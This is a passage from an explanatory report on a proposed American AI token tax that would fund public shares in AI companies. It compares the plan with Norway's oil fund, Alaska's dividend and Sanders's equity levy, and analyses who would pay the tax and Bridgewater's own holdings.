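| Who is in charge | Parliament and the finance ministry set the rules, and the central bank invests | Trustees invest, and the legislature and governor decide on payouts | Nobody named |

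### Norway's oil fund

Norway's fund held 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026) puts that at $2.3 trillion. That is about $410,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people, while each American might get about $1,750 under Bridgewater's plan. The United States would need about $140 trillion to match Norway's savings per person, far more than all US listed companies are worth.

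The Norwegian state puts all its oil and gas revenue into the fund, according to the Ministry of Finance. The government then takes out enough to cover the deficit in the rest of its budget. Under a guideline from 2001, these withdrawals should over time match the fund's expected return after inflation. The government first estimated that return at 4% a year and lowered the estimate to 3% in 2017. At the fund's current size, 3% is about 660 billion kroner, or $12,000 a person. The money pays for roughly a quarter of the government's budget, including hospitals, schools and pensions, rather than being sent to people as cheques. The guideline isn't a law, and governments have withdrawn more in recessions.

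Most of the growth in Norway's fund now comes from its investments. In 2025 it received a little over 300 billion kroner in new money, net of withdrawals, and earned about 2,400 billion, according to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*. Bridgewater's plan would depend on new tax revenue for many years before returns mattered as much.

In mid-2026 Norway's fund had 72.1% of its money in shares and 25.8% in bonds, with small amounts in property and renewable energy (European Pensions, *Norway’s GPFG returns record high 9.4% on its investments in H1 2026*). In late 2025 it owned parts of almost 9,000 companies in 70 countries (AmCham Norway, *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund returns 5.8% amid AI optimism*). It can't buy shares in Norwegian companies. A separate state fund does that, and it is much smaller, at 440 billion kroner (European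 Pensions, *Government Pension Fund Norway returns 7.4% in H1*).

The fund may not hold more than 10% of the voting shares in any one company, or 30% if it is a listed property company. Its average stake is 1.5%, according to Hiru News, a Sri Lankan outlet. If the government bought shares only in Anthropic and OpenAI, the $600 billion in Bridgewater's plan would buy about 20% of the two, so a similar 10% limit would leave half the money unspent. The limit would hardly matter if the government also bought shares in the big chip and data-centre companies.

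Norway's fund can buy shares in a private company only if the company's board has said it intends to list them on an exchange. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global* requires the central bank's board to approve any such purchase above $500 million, and the managers must plan how to sell if the listing never happens. OpenAI might qualify, since it has filed paperwork for a share sale. The mandate also requires at least 60% of the share portfolio to overlap with the fund's benchmark, a broad index of the world's listed companies, so a portfolio of only AI companies would fall far short.

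### Who runs Norway's fund

Four bodies run Norway's sovereign wealth fund. The Storting, Norway's parliament, endorses the main decisions about risk and ethics. The finance ministry turns those decisions into a mandate for the central bank, Norges Bank. The bank's executive board adds its own limits and supervises Norges Bank Investment Management, the division that chooses the investments and votes the shares.

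The government still appoints all nine members of the executive board, who are the bank's governor, two deputies and six outsiders, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Governance framework* (2021). Members serve fixed terms of four or six years, up to a maximum of 12 years in total. Fixed terms and written rules make it harder for a minister to order the fund to buy a favoured company, but an American version would also need politicians to respect them.

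The Norwegian Ministry of Finance insists in the *Executive summary* of one of its reports on the fund that the fund is "not a political instrument", but politicians have intervened in its decisions. Katz (2025) reports in *Norway* that in November 2025 Norway's parliament ordered the fund's managers to postpone ethics-related investment decisions for almost a year while a committee reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, feared that the old rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies because of their work for Israel. The ministry also warned in *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) that other countries might see the fund as an expression of Norwegian foreign policy and react against it.

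Norwegians have little direct say over what their country's fund does. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI*, about the economy after AI matches human abilities, ranks ways of sharing wealth by how much control they give citizens over capital. A basic income gives the least, and a sovereign wealth fund gives only slightly more, because the state still stands between citizens and companies. Bridgewater's plan would give people more control, since they could sell their shares and perhaps vote with them. Their voting power would still depend on each company's rules, as it does for Norway's fund. Hiru News reported in August 2026 that the fund's officials were worried about companies that give founders shares with extra votes.

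### Why Norway invests away from oil

Oil prices rise and fall sharply, and the oil will eventually run out. If Norway kept its savings in its own oil industry, a collapse in the price would reduce the state's revenue and its savings at the same time. Norway instead uses its oil income to buy small stakes in thousands of foreign businesses, most of which do not depend on Norwegian oil.

Investing abroad also protects the rest of Norway's economy. If the government spent all the oil money at home, wages and the krone would rise, making it harder for other exporters, such as fish farmers and shipbuilders, to sell abroad. Economists call this Dutch disease, after the trouble gas discoveries caused Dutch manufacturers in the 1960s and 1970s. The fund is also several times larger than the Oslo stock market, so it could not invest at home without nationalising much of the country's business.

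The separation worked well in 2020. Oil prices collapsed in the pandemic, the state's petroleum revenue fell by more than half and the government took about 300 billion kroner out of the fund. But world share prices recovered quickly, and the fund earned 1,070 billion kroner that year. In 2022 share and bond prices fell and the fund lost 1,637 billion kroner, but the war in Ukraine had driven up gas prices and the state collected record petroleum revenue. Oil and shares can also fall together, as they did in the 2008 financial crisis, but Norway benefits as long as that doesn't always happen.

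In 2017 the central bank advised the government to go further and remove oil and gas companies from the fund's benchmark. They made up only about 6% of its shares. A commission of experts disagreed the following year, mainly because selling them would do little to reduce Norway's dependence on oil. In 2019 the government compromised by having the fund sell companies that only explore for and produce oil and gas, but keep larger ones such as Shell. Norway still owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor outside the fund, so it has never followed the principle completely.

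Bridgewater's plan would do the opposite of what Norway's fund does, because the tax would depend on spending on AI and all of the shares would be in AI companies. Norway's central bank worried about a 6% holding in the industry that supplied the fund's revenue. The equivalent holding under Bridgewater's plan would be 100%.

### A bad year for AI

Suppose the token tax raises $150 billion a year and the government has spent two years' revenue on AI shares. If the shares have kept their value, each American has about $880 worth. In the third year, businesses decide that many of their AI projects aren't worth the money. Spending on AI falls by 30%, and AI shares fall by half.

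The tax now raises $105 billion, enough to buy each person about $310 of new shares instead of $440. The shares each person already owns have fallen in value from $880 to $440. If the government had instead bought shares in companies around the world, the tax would have raised no more, but people would have kept more of their savings. For example, if AI companies made up a fifth of that portfolio and the other shares fell by 10%, each person's $880 would now be worth about $720.

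Buying the world market wouldn't remove all the risk. American technology companies have lately been the Norwegian fund's largest holdings, and AmCham Norway attributes part of the fund's 5.8% return in the third quarter of 2025 to optimism about AI. Bonds can help when shares fall, but they can also lose money even when shares rise. In the third quarter of 2026, the fund's bonds lost 3.5% while its shares gained 0.5%, according to The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026).

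Bridgewater could reply that its aim differs from Norway's. Norway wants to protect a budget that relies heavily on oil, whereas $150 billion is only about 3% of American federal revenue. Jensen wants people to have a stake in the technology that may take their jobs, and a fund that bought the whole market would give them only a small one. If businesses gave up on AI, they would also replace fewer workers, so people would need the shares less.

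That reply is weaker if spending on AI falls because developers undercut one another. People could then lose their jobs while their AI shares lost value, as in the claims handler's example, and shares in the whole market would protect them better.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. The amendment requires the state to put at least 25% of its mineral royalties and similar income into the fund, and forbids spending this principal. The fund now has more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 for each Alaskan. The governor appoints the six trustees of the state corporation that invests the money.

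Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents, including children, a dividend from the earnings of its Permanent Fund. To qualify, they must have lived in the state for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay.

Under the formula in state law, the state adds up the income the fund has realised over five years from interest, rents, company dividends and investments it has sold. It takes 21% of that total and sets aside half of the result for dividends, which it divides among the people who qualify. If the fund realised $4 billion a year, the five-year total would be $20 billion, and 21% of that would be $4.2 billion. Half of that, $2.1 billion, would give each of 630,000 people about $3,300. Using five years of income keeps one bad year from wiping out the dividend.

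### What the dividend did to work

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied whether the dividend made Alaskans work less in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They could not observe Alaska without a dividend, so they built a substitute from other states, a method called synthetic control. They weighted the states so that their combined employment rate closely followed Alaska's before 1982. They compared Alaska with this combination up to 2014, using a large government survey of households.

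The dividend's estimated effect was an increase of 0.1 percentage points in the share of people with a job, although the data could not rule out a rise or fall of about three points. The share of people who worked part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Some people may have used the money to reduce their hours, while others may have taken a part-time job instead of not working.

Jones and Marinescu think two effects cancelled each other out. The dividend may have led some people to work less, but Alaskans also spent it in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more people. They had only about five years of survey data from before the dividend, and those years followed the construction of Alaska's oil pipeline, so other states may not be a good guide to what would have happened in Alaska without the dividend.

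Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept roughly 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year. In *Universal Cash and Crime* (2020), Brett Watson, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer studied police reports from Anchorage, the state's largest city. Incidents involving drugs or alcohol rose by 10% and property crime fell by 8% in the four weeks after the payment.

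These studies are about cash that people could spend immediately. If Americans could sell their AI shares immediately, a gift of $440 a year would probably discourage work even less than Alaska's dividend did. If they had to hold the shares and received only the companies' dividends, the income would be too small to affect their decisions about work or to lift many people out of poverty.

### How politicians cut the dividend

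For more than three decades, the state paid dividends according to the formula. Politicians who wanted the money for something else faced angry voters. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on state government.

Then oil prices collapsed between 2014 and 2016. Alaska had no income tax or statewide sales tax, and the collapse left it billions of dollars short. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the 2016 dividend. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the formula did not oblige the state to pay. The legislature had to approve the money each year, as with any other spending, and the governor could veto it.

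In 2018 Alaska's legislature began to limit how much the state could take from the fund. Since July 2021 the limit has been 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years. But the legislators did not decide how to divide the money between dividends and public services, so they argue about it every year. Senator Sanders's proposed AI fund would also pay out 5%, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*.

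| Year | Dividend | How the state set it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | It followed the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Governor Walker vetoed about half the money |
| 2020 | $992 | The legislature chose a smaller amount |
| 2022 | $3,284 | The legislature raised it when oil prices were high and included $662 for energy costs |
| 2025 | $1,000 | The legislature put most of the money into the state budget |

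Alaska's old dividend formula is still in the law and would have produced a dividend of about $3,800 in 2025. The actual dividend was $1,000, and less than a fifth of the $3.8 billion that the state took from the fund for that budget year went to dividends. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but that amount bought about three times as much then.

Politicians have both cut dividends and promised larger ones. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor in 2018 after promising to pay the full amount set by the formula and make up for earlier cuts, but the legislature would not fund it. In December 2021, the fund's trustees dismissed its executive director, Angela Rodell. She called it political retribution for protecting the fund from larger withdrawals. The governor's office denied any involvement.

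Jensen is therefore right that politicians can take control of a regular payment, even a popular one with a formula in law. Alaska's politicians did so when the alternatives were new taxes or further cuts to schools and other services, and a Congress facing a large deficit would have similar choices. But they have left the principal alone, because the state constitution forbids them to spend it.

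Under Bridgewater's plan, shares already in people's accounts would be at least as hard to take as the principal of Alaska's fund, but the next year's shares would be as easy to cut as Alaska's dividend. People who had received few shares so far would lose the most from a cut.

### The Santiago Principles

In 2008 a group of countries with sovereign wealth funds agreed on 24 voluntary rules, the Santiago Principles, with help from the International Monetary Fund. Western governments had worried that state funds from the Middle East and Asia would buy companies for political reasons. Under the principles, a fund should publish its purpose and its rules for taking in and paying out money. Its owner should set the objectives and appoint the governing body, but leave individual investments to independent managers. The fund should also have an investment policy, limits on risk, a yearly report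 and an independent audit.

The principles define a sovereign wealth fund as one that a government owns, so they would not cover shares held in citizens' own accounts. Some public body would still have to buy the shares, and it might hold billions of dollars' worth before passing them on. The principles are a useful checklist for that body.

The press accounts cover only the first questions on the list, which are the plan's purpose (sharing the benefits of AI) and its source of money. They leave out who would buy the shares, who would supervise and audit the buyer, how it would choose companies and how much it could put into each one. Under the principles, a fund should also explain publicly how it approaches voting. The managers of Norway's fund publish their votes five days before each company's meeting, but Bridgewater hasn't been reported as saying who would vote the plan's shares.

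Under another principle, state funds should invest for financial reasons or disclose any other aims. Congress could satisfy it by stating in the law that the purchases are meant to give the public a stake in AI, even if other shares might earn more.

A harder principle to follow is that a state fund should not use privileged government information to compete with private investors. In one of the safety interviews Bridgewater proposes, for example, an engineer might tell officials that a company's next model has failed a safety test and will be months late. If the officials who buy shares knew this, they could wait for the price to fall, at the expense of investors who did not know. The government would have to keep the interviewers and the buyers apart, as banks separate staff who advise on mergers from those who trade shares. The accounts of the plan do not mention such a barrier.

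### The fund Trump ordered in 2025

The United States has no national fund to build on. On 3 February 2025 President Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce secretaries to draw up a plan for one within 90 days, covering its funding, investments, structure and management. The deadline passed in May 2025 without a published plan. The order only asked for a plan, although the campaigner Scott Santens describes it as "creating" a fund in *A tax system built on labor*.

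The administration has instead taken stakes in companies one at a time. Santens lists Intel, the rare-earths miner MP Materials and U.S. Steel, where the government has only a golden share. Different departments hold these stakes under separate agreements, with no common investment policy and no rule for sharing the gains with citizens.

In June 2026, the government still had no obvious place to put AI shares. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) suggested that if AI companies donated shares to the public, the government might have to use an existing affiliated body or create a new one. No national fund appears to have opened by early December 2026.

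Norway had budget surpluses to put into its fund and Alaska had oil royalties, but the American government was borrowing about $1.8 trillion a year when Trump signed the order. A token tax would give an American fund its own revenue, but as long as the government runs a deficit, it could use that revenue to borrow less. Spending $150 billion on AI shares instead would cost taxpayers $6 billion a year in interest at a rate of 4%, so citizens would gain only if the shares returned more than that.

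## Who would gain and who would pay?

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI would probably send the token tax to the Treasury, but they might recover it from their customers. The tax's incidence, meaning who ends up poorer because of it, determines who really pays for the shares under Bridgewater's plan.

### Three ways to bear a 35% tax

Suppose an insurance company spends $100 million a year on AI. If the developer absorbs the tax, the insurer still pays $100 million. The developer keeps about $74 million of that and the government gets $26 million. The developer's shareholders lose, unless the developer can pay its staff less or negotiate cheaper computing. Anthropic would have struggled to absorb the tax in the third quarter of 2026, when it made an operating loss even without the tax.

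If the developer adds the whole tax to its price, the insurer pays $135 million. If the insurer then keeps its premiums the same because it fears losing customers, its profit falls by $35 million. That hurts its owners, and its employees may get smaller pay rises.

The insurer could instead raise premiums by $35 million. Its policyholders, including those who have never used a chatbot, would then pay the tax. *AI tax debate misses*, a commentary from the Mexican university UDLAP, predicts that a token tax would quickly spread costs across the whole economy in this way.

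Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, such as a personal subscription, and exempt business use to avoid discouraging investment in AI. The exemption would keep the tax from raising insurance premiums, but it would also cover AI that does an employee's work. Bridgewater wants to end the tax advantage of that kind of AI. Without business customers, the tax would also raise far less than $600 billion.

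### What determines the split

In a competitive market, the side that can change its behaviour less easily bears more of a tax. Economists measure this by how much the quantity changes when the price changes by 1%:

buyers' share of the tax = sellers' response ÷ (sellers' response + buyers' response)

If a 1% price rise leads sellers to offer 3% more AI and buyers to use 1% less, buyers bear 3/(3 + 1), or 75%, of a small tax.

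When computing power is scarce, sellers bear most of the tax, because they cannot offer much more at any price and customers are already paying as much as they are willing to. If the shortage Jensen expects lasts well into 2027, the tax might at first fall mainly on developers and the owners of chips and data centres. Customers would pay more of the tax once companies had built more capacity.

Who pays also depends on how much competition there is. In the earlier example, a single developer could charge an insurer $60,000 for a model that cost $10,000 to run and replaced a $70,000 claims handler. A 35% tax would raise the bill to $81,000, making it cheaper for the insurer to keep the claims handler. To keep the sale, the developer would cut its price to just under $51,900, or about $70,000 with the tax. The insurer would pay about $10,000 more than before, and the developer would receive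 about $8,100 less. The claims handler would still lose her job, because the developer would still make a large profit at the lower price.

If five developers compete and charge $12,000, each makes a profit of only $2,000, too little to cover a tax of about $4,000. The insurer would have to pay most of the tax, but its total bill would be at most $16,200, far less than the claims handler's wages.

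Customers might not notice the tax if AI kept getting cheaper. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, estimates that token prices have recently fallen roughly 200-fold a year, presumably for models of similar ability. Even if the price of a task only halved, from $100 to $50, the customer's bill would fall to $67.50 with the tax, though that is $17.50 more than they would pay without it.

### Evidence from other taxes

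Irwin and colleagues say economists still need to model, among other things, how much of a token tax companies would pass on to customers. Existing sales taxes offer some evidence. When OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Plus for $20 a month in 2023, German customers also paid 19% value-added tax, for a total of about $23.80. OpenAI did not lower its base price to absorb the tax, though it may simply have wanted the same base price everywhere.

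Large technology companies have also passed the cost of taxes aimed at them on to customers. After France introduced a 3% tax on the revenue of big digital companies in 2019, Amazon raised its fees for French sellers by 3%. Google added 2% to British advertisers' bills in 2020 because of a similar British tax. These taxes were much smaller than 35%, and the sellers and advertisers may have passed the increases on to their own customers.

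Philadelphia's tax on sweetened drinks was closer in size. Stephan Seiler, Anna Tuchman and Song Yao found in *The Impact of Soda Taxes* (2021) that shops passed on 97% of it, which raised prices by 34%. Sales in the city fell by 46%, but more than half of the lost sales moved to shops outside it. The AI Daily Brief reports a similar worry that a token tax would lead American businesses to switch to foreign AI providers. Irwin and colleagues would collect the tax where people use the AI, so foreign providers would owe it too. Companies that download a free model and run it themselves would still avoid the tax.

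Businesses don't always pass a tax change on to customers. In 2009 France cut value-added tax on restaurant meals from 19.6% to 5.5%. Youssef Benzarti and Dorian Carloni found in *Who Really Benefits from Consumption Tax Cuts?* (2019) that restaurant owners kept more than half of the gain, while prices fell only a little. But businesses tend to pass on tax increases more readily than tax cuts. On balance, users would probably pay most of a token tax in the long run, although the shortage of computing power could delay that for a year or two.

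### Who owns American shares now?

Any part of the tax that companies absorbed would fall mainly on rich households, because they own most of the shares. The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts, which combine a household survey with national totals, show that in 2025 the richest 10% of households by wealth owned about 87% of the shares and mutual funds that households hold, worth roughly $50 trillion. That is lower than the 93% that Berggruen and Gardels report for 2024, partly because the Federal Reserve revises its estimates when it gets new survey data. The figures leave out workplace retirement plans, which are somewhat more evenly spread.

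The table shows the estimated effects if the government bought $600 billion of shares and divided them equally, and nobody resold them. The estimates assume households sell to the government in proportion to what they own.

| Households by wealth | Part of all household shares, 2025 | After an equal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50% | 49.4% |
| Next 9% | 37% | 36.7% |
| Next 40% | 12% | 12.3% |
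| Poorer half | 1% | 1.6% |

The poorer half of households would own about 60% more in shares than before, but still very little. Their average holding would rise from about $7,500 to about $12,000, although many of them now own no shares. To raise their holdings to 10% of the total, the government would have to distribute about $9 trillion. At $150 billion a year, that would take about 60 years, even if the market did not grow.

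### Three households

On the lower reading of Bridgewater's estimate, if Americans paid the whole $150 billion a year through higher prices, the average person would pay about $440 and receive about the same amount in shares. The plan would then redistribute only because some people use more AI than others, directly or through the things they buy.

The next table follows three households of average size, about 2.5 people. Each receives about $1,100 in shares a year.

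- The first uses 40% as much AI as the average household and owns no shares.
- The second uses an average amount of AI and owns about $110,000 in shares, which is 0.3 times the national average.
- The third uses three times as much AI as the average and owns about $3.4 million in shares, nine times the average.

The national average is high because a few households own so much. The figures show the value of the new shares minus the household's part of the tax.

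| Household | Users pay the whole tax | Users and shareholders pay half each | Shareholders pay the whole tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little AI, no shares | +$660 | +$880 | +$1,100 |
| Average AI, some shares | $0 | +$385 | +$770 |
| Much AI, many shares | −$2,200 | −$5,500 | −$8,800 |

The general formula is

yearly gain = $1,100 × (1 − *cu* − (1 − *c*)*s*)

where *c* is the fraction of the tax that users pay, *u* is the household's AI use relative to the average and *s* is its shareholding relative to the average. It makes little difference here whether AI developers or their business customers absorb the tax, because the same households own most of both. The table leaves out foreign shareholders, who would bear some of the tax if companies absorbed it.

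It is hard to know how much AI use differs between rich and poor. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of American college graduates had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of people with no education beyond high school. But if most of the tax reached people through the prices of insurance, groceries and other purchases, total spending would better indicate who pays it. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2023 spending survey, the poorest fifth of households by income spent roughly two-thirds as much per person as the average, and the richest fifth roughly one and a half times as much. On that basis, someone in the poorest fifth would gain about $150 a year and someone in the richest fifth would lose about $220.

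The timing is worse for people with little money. The household that uses little AI would pay $440 more for its purchases during the year and receive $1,100 in shares. If the law barred it from selling the shares, it would have $440 less for food and rent. The plan would, in effect, force the average household to save by investing in AI companies.

The tax would also discourage some worthwhile uses of AI. Suppose a task is worth $120 to a customer and a model can do it for $100. With the tax it costs $135, so the customer gives up the task, loses the $20 benefit and pays no tax. If each 1% increase in price reduced use by about 1%, a fully passed-on tax would cut use by about 26%, and for every dollar the government raised, customers would lose about 16 cents of benefit from the uses they gave up. The average person would therefore be slightly worse off. The loss would be smaller if some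 businesses now use AI only because they would owe payroll tax on employees.

### People who would get too little, or nothing

An equal distribution would give a claims handler who lost her job to AI the same $440 as a software engineer whose pay had doubled because of it. Jensen expects 14% of jobs to "change fundamentally" within three years, according to East Money (东方财富网). In the United States that would be about 22 million jobs. If a tenth of those workers were laid off, $150 billion would give each of them about $68,000.

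Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, argues in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* that displaced people will need support, such as longer unemployment benefits, even if AI creates as many jobs as it destroys. The new jobs may come later and go to other people. Bridgewater suggests spending some of the revenue on displaced workers, which would partly meet this need.

Deciding who counts as displaced by AI could be difficult. For decades, the United States gave extra help to workers who could show that foreign trade had contributed to their layoff. A similar test for AI would invite disputes whenever a company introduced a new AI model and lost a big customer in the same year. Supporting everyone who loses a job would avoid those disputes but cost more.

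The roughly 23 million noncitizens who live in the United States would pay the tax through higher prices, like everyone else. If they used an average amount of AI and Congress excluded them from the plan, they would pay about $10 billion a year towards other people's shares, and each citizen would get about $30 more.

Foreign customers might also pay. If a third of the taxed spending came from abroad and sellers passed on the whole tax, foreigners would pay $50 billion a year and receive no shares. The average American would then get about $150 more in shares than they paid in tax. Congress may not be able to tax sales to foreign customers, because the Constitution forbids taxes on "Articles exported from any State", although it is unclear whether that covers a service such as AI. Other countries could respond with taxes of their own.

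Irwin and colleagues prefer that each country tax the AI its own people use, which would also bring some revenue to countries without a big AI industry. That would still do little for a call-centre worker in Manila whom an American bank had replaced with AI. The bank would pay the American tax, and American citizens would get the shares. The Windfall Trust, which studies how to share the economic gains from AI, raises the question of international inequality in *Brief #12* when discussing two other proposals to give Americans a stake in AI companies.

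### What Bridgewater stands to gain

Bridgewater owns shares in many companies that the plan would affect. Large American investment managers must disclose most of their US-listed shares every three months. On 30 September 2026, Bridgewater disclosed $23 billion of investments in 974 positions, according to a Bloomberg analysis that the Chinese financial site CFi.CN reported. The table shows how some of its holdings had changed since the end of June.

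| Company | Change in number of shares | Holding on 30 September |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Down 30% | 2.7 million shares ($614 million) |
| Broadcom | Almost none | 1.3 million shares ($462 million) |
| Alphabet (class A) | Down 65% | 460,000 shares |
| Amazon | Down 52% | 971,000 shares |
| Qualcomm | Up more than fivefold | 878,000 shares |
| Micron | Roughly doubled | 237,000 shares |

Bridgewater also cut its stake in Microsoft, according to IBTimes UK's *Ray Dalio's Bridgewater Associates Drastically Cuts Mag 7 Holdings in Q3* (2026). Bridgewater's holding in SanDisk, which makes memory chips, rose from 317 shares to 66,756, according to Beren's *Billionaire Ray Dalio's Bridgewater Grew Its SanDisk Stake* (2026).

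Bridgewater's trades in the quarter when it published its main AI policy paper look more like a bet on memory and other hardware than preparation for the plan. It bought shares in chip makers, which could raise suspicion because the token tax would not fall on most chip sales. But it also sold almost a third of its Nvidia shares and cut its holdings in Alphabet and Amazon, two companies whose shares a government buying "leading AI companies" might well have bought.

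These disclosures cover only part of what Bridgewater manages, which is more than $100 billion. They leave out most bets that prices will fall, foreign shares, private companies and many derivatives. Beren (2026), in *Billionaire Ray Dalio's Bridgewater Keeps 16% of Its $23 Billion Stock Portfolio*, warned that the filing leaves out more than it shows. The 16% in the title is invested in funds that track the S&P 500 index, and these funds also hold a lot of AI shares. Most of the money belongs to Bridgewater's clients, so the firm would gain mainly through its fees.

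Jensen has had a more direct financial interest. He put his own money into OpenAI's first funding round and was later one of Anthropic's first investors, according to Fortune (2024). If he still has those stakes, the tax would probably lower their value by more than the government's purchases would raise it. He has also long been interested in AI safety. Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen* mentions his charitable work on AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to help others.

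HedgeCo.Net reports that Bridgewater has acknowledged it would have to pay the taxes and follow the regulations it recommends. This counts in its favour, but the cost may be small. If the firm spent $50 million a year on AI models, a 35% tax would cost it at most $17.5 million a year, and rival hedge funds would pay the tax too. Jensen has also suggested taxing the income AI's work produces, as people's income is taxed, according to East Money. That could cost Bridgewater much more, because it runs a fund that relies mainly on machine learning.

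Observers quoted by the New York Post said Bridgewater's investments could benefit if AI adoption were smoother and less contested. Bridgewater has warned its clients about a populist backlash, which could grow as more households face higher electricity bills, and thinks AI could become a central issue in the 2028 election.

An investor could therefore support the tax as a kind of insurance. Suppose the tax would lower the value of a portfolio of AI shares by 5%, but would remove a one-in-five chance of a backlash that would halve it. That risk would lower the portfolio's expected value by 10%, so the investor would be better off with the tax. Millions of Americans with retirement savings in AI companies have the same interest, and so do workers who would benefit from a less chaotic transition.

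Bridgewater's interests are a good reason to ask the firm for the calculations behind its $600 billion estimate, and to keep it and other investors from helping to choose the companies. For example, including Nvidia and Broadcom would give the government a reason to buy shares in two companies in which Bridgewater had more than $1 billion invested at the end of September. The firm's interests don't affect who would end up paying the tax or how much the shares would be worth.

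## How does the plan differ from other proposals for public ownership of AI?

Before Bridgewater's plan reached the news in October 2026, a senator, a candidate for Congress, OpenAI and President Trump had all suggested giving Americans a stake in AI companies. Bridgewater's plan differs mainly in that the government would pay for the shares. Under the other proposals, the stake would come from an equity levy (a tax that a company pays by issuing new shares to the public), warrants to buy shares later at a fixed price, or shares that companies give up voluntarily or as part of a deal.

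### Four ways to get 5% of a company

Suppose an AI company has 10 billion shares worth $100 each, or $1 trillion in total. The government could buy 5% of them for $50 billion. With a 5% levy, the company would instead issue about 526 million new shares to the public. The company would still be worth $1 trillion, but each share would be worth $95, so the existing owners would lose $50 billion. A gift of new shares would have the same effect.

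Warrants might give the government ten years to buy those 526 million new shares at $150 each. If the company's value doubled, the government would pay about $79 billion for shares worth about $104 billion. If the value halved, the warrants would be worthless. Granting them would still cost the existing owners something from the start, because an investor would pay for the chance of a large gain. The Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to value such rights, puts each warrant at about $57, assuming 4% interest rates and 50% yearly volatility in the share price.

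| Method | Public pays now | Existing owners give up | Public's result if the value doubles | Public's result if the value halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying 5% | $50 billion | Nothing | +$50 billion | −$25 billion |
| 5% levy or gift | Nothing | $50 billion | +$100 billion | +$25 billion |
| 50% levy | Nothing | $500 billion | +$1 trillion | +$250 billion |
| Warrants for 5% | Nothing | About $30 billion | +$25 billion | $0 |

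A common objection to buying shares at full price is that the public could lose money, which it could not if it received the shares through a levy. A one-time levy of 3.5% on the wider group of developers, chip makers and data-centre owners, worth about $17 trillion, would raise about $600 billion in shares. That could give each American the same $1,750 in shares without a token tax.

Users would probably pay most of a token tax in the long run, while the levy would fall mainly on the rich households that own most shares. A company could not easily pass a one-time levy on to its customers, because it would owe the same number of shares whatever it charged them.

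Bridgewater's method would cost more, but it would avoid a legal fight over whether the government may demand shares. Investors would also have less reason to fear that the government would take part of their future investments.

### The equity levy

In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz proposed a one-time tax, paid in shares, on companies with generative AI, which produces text, images, music or code. Developers trained their models on people's writing, pictures and conversations, largely without permission, so the professors think the whole public should own part of the result.

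They leave the rate to politicians, but they do not want the government to have a controlling stake. The Treasury would decide which companies count as AI companies and could exempt small ones. It could also include suppliers, such as chip makers, that earn much of their revenue from AI developers.

The shares could go directly to citizens, as in Bridgewater's plan, or into a public fund. Bearer-Friend and Polcz think people would notice their own shares more, but that a fund would have more influence over companies. The fund would keep its shares and could borrow against them if it needed cash.

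Sweden faced a similar choice between making companies hand over shares and buying them. In 1976 the economist Rudolf Meidner proposed, on behalf of the country's largest trade union federation, that bigger companies issue shares worth 20% of their yearly profits to funds controlled by workers, which would eventually have owned most of Swedish industry. After years of argument, the government adopted a milder version in 1984, in which five funds bought shares on the stock market with money from new taxes on profits and payrolls. Business owners fought that version too, even though the funds paid the market price, because they also objected to the taxes and to who would own the shares. A new government abolished the funds after the 1991 election.

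### Half of every AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. In an essay excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), Bearer-Friend and Polcz later wrote that he had taken up their framework. But Sanders would take 50% of each company, far more than the limited stake they had described.

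His levy would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, the hardware inside them, advanced robots or large AI models. A model counts as large if training it took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a level that OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed in 2023. Nvidia and Anthropic would each owe half their shares. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from AI. That would be very hard for Alphabet, which uses AI throughout its search engine and advertising. A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%.

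The shares would go into a national fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, estimates that a yearly payout of 5% could give everyone in America more than $1,000. Dividing $350 billion among 340 million people gives roughly that amount, but the bill does not guarantee the payment. Congress would decide each year how much to send to people and how much to spend on health care, education or housing, much as Alaska's politicians do.

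The source of the cash is also unclear. Ordinary dividends of 1% or less would bring the fund at most $70 billion a year, or about $205 a person. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. The fund could use its votes to demand bigger dividends, but that would take money from companies that need it for computing power. Otherwise, the government would have to borrow or find the money elsewhere.

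Sanders's office argues that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares. But if the shares lost half their value, a payment of about $1,030 would fall to about $515, which would hurt people who had come to rely on it.

### Who would vote Sanders's shares?

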